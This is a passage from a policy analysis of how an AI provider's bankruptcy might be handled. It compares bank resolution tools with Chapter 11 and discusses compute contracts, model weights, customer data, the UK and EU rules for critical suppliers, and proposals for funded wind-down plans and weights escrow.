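| Plan the failure in advance | Name who would run the model, and on whose computers | None |
| Authority declares the bank failing | Regulator steps in before the cash runs out | None; the company or its creditors must file for bankruptcy |
| Bridge bank | Temporary public operator of the model | None; a court can leave the managers in charge or appoint a trustee |
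| Bail-in | Lenders and computing suppliers become owners | Chapter 11, by a plan that creditors vote on and a court approves |
| Stop partners from cancelling contracts | Keep data centres serving the model | Chapter 11, if the company pays for what it uses |
| Emergency loans | Money for computing while customers move | No dedicated lender; private loans that a court approves |
| Transfer to a buyer | Sale of the weights, contracts and customers | Court-approved sale, subject to competition and foreign-investment rules |

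AI companies have no equivalent of a bank supervisor, and this matters most at the start of a failure. A supervisor can step in while a bank still has money, but an AI company's managers choose when to file for bankruptcy. If they keep hoping for another round of investment, they may not file until the company can no longer pay for computing, which leaves no time to arrange a handover.

Money for the handover would be easier to find than it is for a bank. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, and earned about $90 million a day. If an administrator stopped training new models, customers' payments might cover the cost of serving them. Unlike depositors in a failed bank, an AI provider's customers keep paying as long as the service works. OpenAI's 2025 losses suggest that it would have less money to spare, though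 this depends heavily on how much of its spending went on training.

Computing contracts are an AI company's equivalent of a bank's debts. Anthropic can end a deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from 2027, but a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. In Chapter 11 it could cancel either, and the supplier would join the other unsecured creditors with a claim for its losses. A supplier generally can't end a contract just because its customer is bankrupt. The result would resemble a bail-in, except that cloud companies would take much of the loss and the process would last months unless the creditors had agreed beforehand.

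Anthropic also has convertible notes, and Amazon holds about $6.2 billion of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Like bail-in bonds, these notes can turn into shares, but their holders want to convert when the company is doing well, while authorities convert bail-in bonds when a bank has failed.

The failed company's creditors would have a claim on the value of its model weights. Ordinary customers would have no right to a copy, because they pay for answers and not for the model. A cloud company with its own licence to run the weights might be able to keep running them, since US law lets holders of some intellectual-property licences keep using the licensed property after its owner goes bankrupt. Whether it could do so would depend on contracts that outsiders have not seen.

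A bankruptcy court looks mainly for the best price. The US government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but an American buyer would not have to keep the seller's safety policies unless another law required it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust elects most of the company's directors. The trust would not transfer to someone who bought only the model weights and customer contracts.

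When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within three days to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. A bankrupt AI provider could lose its engineers just as quickly. Courts can approve bonuses for people who stay, but neither a court nor a resolution authority can force anyone to stay. A bank in resolution is less vulnerable to losing staff, because more people know how to run a payment system.

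**Customers' data.** Companies send AI providers their code, contracts and medical notes. The nearest precedent for a bankruptcy involving such sensitive data is 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that went bankrupt in 2025 with its customers' DNA records as its most valuable asset. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine the privacy risks, many states objected to a sale, and the company's co-founder bought it through a non-profit. The law therefore gives personal data some protection, but it does less for a business that has paid to adapt a provider's model to its own work, since getting its data back does not give it a working copy of the model.

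Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the obvious candidates to buy Anthropic. They already host Claude, and together they handled 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. They also compete with Anthropic and would be its largest creditors, with fixed commitments of $110 billion to Amazon and at least $114.5 billion to Google. Competition authorities would have to choose between protecting competition and allowing a rescue, as Britain did over Lloyds TSB and HBOS. A cloud company might also prefer to wait, since it could pick up many of the customers without paying for the company.

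Governments can sometimes change who runs a company without any of these procedures. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026, and the White House was instrumental in his return, CBS News reports. The American government had put no money into Nvidia, whereas the British government got Goodwin out of RBS in 2008 by putting up £20 billion. Such influence might help to hold a failing provider together for a few days, but it gives creditors and customers no rules to rely on.

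### What finance regulators can ask of suppliers

British and European Union rules for critical suppliers focus more on the service than on the supplier's finances. In Britain, a supplier that the Treasury designates as a critical third party must map what its service depends on, test the service against severe but plausible disruptions and report serious incidents. It must also plan for the end of the service, including how customers would switch providers and get their data back. Regulators can order it to act and, as a last resort, restrict its dealings with financial firms.

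The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates technology suppliers partly through the banks that use them. A bank must have an exit strategy for any supplier that supports a critical function, and its contract must provide for the return of its data if the supplier becomes insolvent. European authorities also directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. If a designated supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, require banks to stop using it. A supplier based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within twelve months of being designated.

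The fines are small. European authorities can fine a supplier that withholds information up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the maximum would have been about $126,000 a day, or $23 million in total. The authorities' power over the supplier's customers is more serious, but using it would also hurt the banks, and it would affect only the supplier's sales to financial firms.

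Neither Britain's first list of critical suppliers nor the EU's includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft are on both lists and sell AI models through their clouds, so the rules may cover some models indirectly. Neither set of rules protects a hospital or passport office that relies on the same models.

### Plans for an orderly closure

Laws written specifically for AI deal mainly with safety. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, but it does not let the Commission order anyone to keep one running. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither requires a plan for bankruptcy. The US Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, but this would help little if the supplier could not pay for electricity.

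Proposals for AI-specific insolvency rules are much less developed than proposals for bank-like duties that rise with a company's size, but legislators could borrow from other industries. Britain has a special administration process for energy suppliers, in which a court appoints an administrator to keep customers supplied. The government used it when Bulb failed in November 2021 and lent the money to keep the company going. About 1.5 million customers moved to Octopus Energy a year later. British financial regulators also expect many firms that are not banks to write wind-down plans explaining how they would close without harming customers and how they would fund the closure.

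A similar rule for AI could require a critical provider to keep enough cash to run its existing models for, for example, 90 days after a failure. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, that would be about $4.5 billion, less than 4 per cent of the cash it held. The amount would be lower if training were excluded, and higher if the provider grew. The provider would also have to arrange in advance for a cloud host to keep serving the models, and name the staff the host would need. This would cost a well-funded provider little. The rule would matter most for providers that could not afford it, and their managers would probably oppose it as a threat to American leadership in AI.

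Such a law would work best in the provider's home country. Britain could appoint an administrator for OpenAI's or Anthropic's British subsidiary, but if the subsidiary only sells access, the administrator would control its contracts and offices but not the model. Software customers have long dealt with a similar problem through escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. A British agency could ask for a model's weights to be held in Britain under the same arrangement, and test the copy every year. A provider would be reluctant to give up control of such valuable files, and a small customer could not insist. The US government could also forbid the release, as it did with access to Fable 5.
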